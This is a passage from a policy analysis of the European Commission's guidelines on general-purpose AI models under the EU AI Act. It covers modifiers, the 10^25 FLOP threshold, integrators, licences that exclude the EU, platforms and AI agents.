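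A modifier can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting test results. This provides a small part of the capability test Microsoft wanted, but the modifier must notify the Commission first, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Planned safety measures are not grounds for exemption.

Orrick points out that compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could still pursue a company that removed a powerful model's safeguards with little training. The Commission's FAQ suggests that it would rarely do so. Orrick also notes that the guidelines leave open whether a company must count successive modifications together. If not, a company could split a large modification into several smaller ones.

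### The 10^25 threshold

Microsoft asked the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025, arguing that the existing one covered models less capable than those lawmakers had meant to cover. The guidelines could not do this because the Act itself sets the threshold, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a separate legal instrument.

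France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In October 2025, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews of compute thresholds. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). There is no clear sign that the threshold or section 3.2.2 has changed since then.

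Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would free some modifiers from the systemic-risk duties, but they could acquire the ordinary duties with a hundredth of the compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would normally no longer count as having systemic risk, so the fallback threshold for a modifier that did not know the model's training compute would drop from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

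## When building a product on someone else's model makes a company its provider

An integrator doesn't change the model, so the compute thresholds for modifiers do not apply. Under the AI Office's draft, if one company supplies a model and another builds it into a system, the supplier is the provider of the model and the integrator is the provider of the system only.

The developer would have counted as the provider whether it had supplied the model inside or outside the EU. A Californian developer that sold only to North American customers would have become a provider under the Act as soon as one of them launched a product in the EU that used the model. The AI Office offered such developers no way to avoid this.

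### The chatbot and the app

A company is a provider only if it places the model on the market, and the AI Office listed nine examples of doing so. Most involved supplying the model itself, for instance through an online interface or as a download. In two others, the model was built into a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store, and the AI Office did not say who had built it in. Only the last example was limited to "the provider's own products or services", which suggested that the chatbot and the app might be another company's.

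The Act's definitions suggest that the Madrid insurer did not become a model provider when it launched its chatbot, although the list, read on its own, could make it one. Only the first supply of a model in the EU counts as placing it on the market, and the Paris laboratory had already supplied this model there. A provider must also have developed the model or had it developed, and the insurer had done neither. The list was carelessly drafted, but the legal risk to an integrator using a model already on sale in the EU was small.

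AFME called the examples "too vague", citing the chatbot example, and asked for examples of what definitely does not count. The European Commission added the words "for the first time on the Union market" throughout the list in the final guidelines. But in the chatbot and app examples, those words describe the chatbot or app, not the model, so a new chatbot built on an old model still fits the literal wording. The Commission gave no examples of what falls outside the definition. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) describes the clarifications as useful but "not in themselves sufficient".

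### Internal tools and corporate groups

AFME also argued that an internal tool, such as a chatbot that a bank's staff open in a browser, should not bring a model provider's duties merely because of how people access it. It said that supplying a model to another company in the same corporate group should not count as placing it on the market either. It cited section 2.3 of the Blue Guide, under which a manufacturer that makes a product for its own use is not placing it on the market.

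That argument is stronger for a single company than for a group, whose members are usually separate legal persons. Most banks don't need the argument, because a bank that buys a model already on sale in the EU is not its provider, and passing the model on to a subsidiary is not the first supply. It matters mainly to a bank that builds its own model or modifies one heavily enough to become its provider.

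Recital 97 contains a narrower exemption for such a bank. The model duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A bank's own model for summarising meeting notes would be exempt, but one for deciding loan applications would not, even if only employees used it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

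The Commission's final list now counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the process is essential for serving third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. AFME had asked for an example of internal use that does not count, but the Commission only implied that minor internal uses are exempt. It also did not mention corporate groups, so a bank that builds a model in Frankfurt and gives it to its Paris subsidiary still can't be sure that the subsidiary's use is internal.

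### Developers that stay out of the EU

The Commission dealt with integration in a new section, 3.1.3. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and supplies the system in the EU, it has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. If it first supplies the model to another company in the EU, which then builds it into a system, the developer is the model's provider and the other company may be the system's provider.

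The new rule concerns models that developers supply outside the EU. Once an integrator sells a system containing such a model in the EU, the model also counts as being on the EU market. The developer is still its provider, as in the draft, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If the exclusion meets these conditions, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

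Suppose the Californian developer licenses its model to a software company in Toronto, which builds a tool for reviewing contracts and sells it to Spanish law firms. The developer is the model's provider if the licence doesn't mention Europe, but the Toronto company is the provider if the licence clearly rules out the EU.

| Who supplies the unmodified model to whom | Model's provider in the draft | Model's provider in the final guidelines |
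|---|---|---|
| Paris laboratory to Madrid insurer | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Californian developer to Toronto company, EU not mentioned | Developer | Developer |
| Californian developer to Toronto company, EU clearly excluded | Developer | Toronto company |

In the last case, the Toronto company would have all the ordinary duties of a provider for a model it did not train, whereas a modifier's duties cover only the modification. If the model had systemic risk, the company would have the extra duties as well.

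The company could rarely comply without the developer's help, and a developer that has excluded the EU has little reason to give any. The open-source exemption would probably not help either, because the Commission requires an open licence to let anyone obtain and use the model, and gives country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination in access. Selling in the EU would probably also breach the company's licence. In practice, the rule mostly discourages companies from bringing in models whose developers have excluded the EU.

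The Commission said it wanted all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act. Neither AFME nor Microsoft had asked for this rule. Its legal basis is open to question because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the Toronto company could argue that it did neither. The Commission also didn't explain what makes an exclusion clear enough. A sentence in the licence might be sufficient, or the developer might also have to act against customers who ignore it.

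### Platforms and contracts

Microsoft, which sells access to other developers' models through its cloud business, wanted the draft's exemption for hosts of online repositories to cover "proprietary platform services" as well. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it also asked that a platform and a developer be allowed to decide by contract which of them was the provider.

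Microsoft then asked for confirmation that, in such cases, the original developer would have the model duties and the platform would count only as a supplier of "AI tools, processes and/or services". If the original developer always had those duties, the contract would seem unnecessary for assigning them. The request makes more sense as a way for platforms to confirm in writing that they are not responsible.

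The Commission replaced "public repository" with "public catalogue, hub, or repository" in its list of examples. This looks like a concession to platforms, but the example covers only models offered for direct download, and many customers of commercial platforms run models on the platform's servers instead. The section on integration helps Microsoft more. It says that a developer that first supplies its model to a downstream company in the EU is the provider, and a platform could well count as such a company. Platforms may therefore get most of what they wanted, even though the Commission did not adopt their definition. It remains unclear how the rules treat a platform that offers European customers a model whose developer has excluded the EU, because the new rule mentions only companies that build the model into a system.

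The Commission did not adopt the request on contracts. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists "contractual arrangements" as a factor in deciding who the provider is in a consortium, but the Commission's text calls only for a case-by-case assessment. A developer can avoid being the provider by excluding the EU in its licence, but if it sells the model in the EU, a contract clause alone can't make a customer the provider.

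### Information for integrators

AFME complained that developers don't disclose their training compute, and suggested that chip makers and cloud companies might have to change their service terms to supply the data, as they do for carbon emissions. But a company that integrates a model without modifying it rarely needs to know the training compute. Information about the model's capabilities and limits is more useful to it. Article 53 already requires providers to supply that information, and AFME did not ask for more of it.

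BSA (2025) called for "clear, proportionate rules for downstream providers", the Act's term for integrators. But the only downstream companies BSA discussed in its press release on the submission were modifiers. No known response to the consultation from a startup association or civil-society group discusses integrators.

Papers on other policies add little evidence. *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025), an industry letter about the Code of Practice, asked for a Code that would suit companies "modifying, building on and deploying" models, but it complained of legal uncertainty only for those that fine-tune or modify them. CCIA Europe's *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025) is a response on AI adoption, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) is about simplifying the Act, so neither shows what the groups' members wanted from this draft.

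In the final guidelines, the Commission noted that integrators can complain to the AI Office if a model's provider breaks the rules. It also said that to qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system. Integrators should therefore get some information even from developers that are exempt from the documentation duties.

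### Agents and scaffolding

An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or fixing a program. Its builder often connects an unmodified third-party model to tools like a browser or an email account, and may add a memory and code that calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. This surrounding software, known as scaffolding, can greatly extend what a product does without changing the model's parameters.

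The AI Office's draft excluded scaffolding from a model's cumulative training compute because scaffolding improves the model's capabilities when it runs, not during training. The final annex no longer mentions scaffolding. The omission makes no difference for a model without systemic risk, because only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts, and scaffolding does not update them.

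The final text is less clear for models with systemic risk, but running an agent should not count towards their training compute. The general rule for these models is to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which someone could stretch to cover an agent's operation. However, the figure is meant to measure training, and recital 111 refers to activities before deployment. A builder that trains the model on records of the agent's work becomes a modifier, and the compute used for that training counts. For a model with systemic risk, the compute used to generate the records also counts, unless the records are publicly accessible.

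An agent's builder is therefore normally an integrator. A modifier becomes a provider only if its changes to the model itself cause a "significant change" in capabilities. Scaffolding doesn't meet that test, even if it improves results, because the Commission treats integrating a model as separate from modifying it. Agents illustrate well FIZ Karlsruhe's point that a model's answers can improve without further training, but the guidelines leave such improvements to the rules for systems. The builder would still be the model's provider if it had developed the model itself, or if it brought to Europe a model whose developer had excluded the EU.

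The agent may also be a "general-purpose AI system", which Article 3(66) defines as a system based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. An office agent that writes code, books travel and answers email probably qualifies, but the Madrid insurer's chatbot doesn't if it can only handle claims. Neither classification makes the builder the provider of the model. The AI Office added to the confusion by citing Article 3(66) in its draft for "downstream provider", which the Act defines in Article 3(68).

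The builder of a general-purpose agent can still face more duties under the rules for AI systems. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. To avoid this classification, the builder of an office agent might need to rule out uses such as screening job applicants.

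### What the Commission has said about agents since

Neither AFME's response nor BSA's press release mentioned agents. Microsoft came closest, with a benchmark category in its paper called "Autonomy, planning and tool use", but it did not discuss who provides the model inside an agent.

The Commission addressed agents more directly in 2026. In April its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covered them "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission had updated its FAQs by 12 May to confirm that the Act applies to agents.

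The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The 2025 guidelines still assign the model duties to the model's provider, so the agent's builder doesn't take on both sets. The FAQ adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. Model developers could therefore face more duties as agents spread, even when other companies build the agents.

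The builder has its own duties as the provider of a system. Mayer Brown reports that under the transparency guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent is reasonably likely to deal with people, its builder must design it to make these disclosures by default.

The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that agents need a dedicated analysis because tool use and multi-step planning amplify risks that the existing rules address only in principle. The FAQ does not discuss whether scaffolding can make a builder the model's provider, so builders still have to rely on the 2025 guidelines for that.
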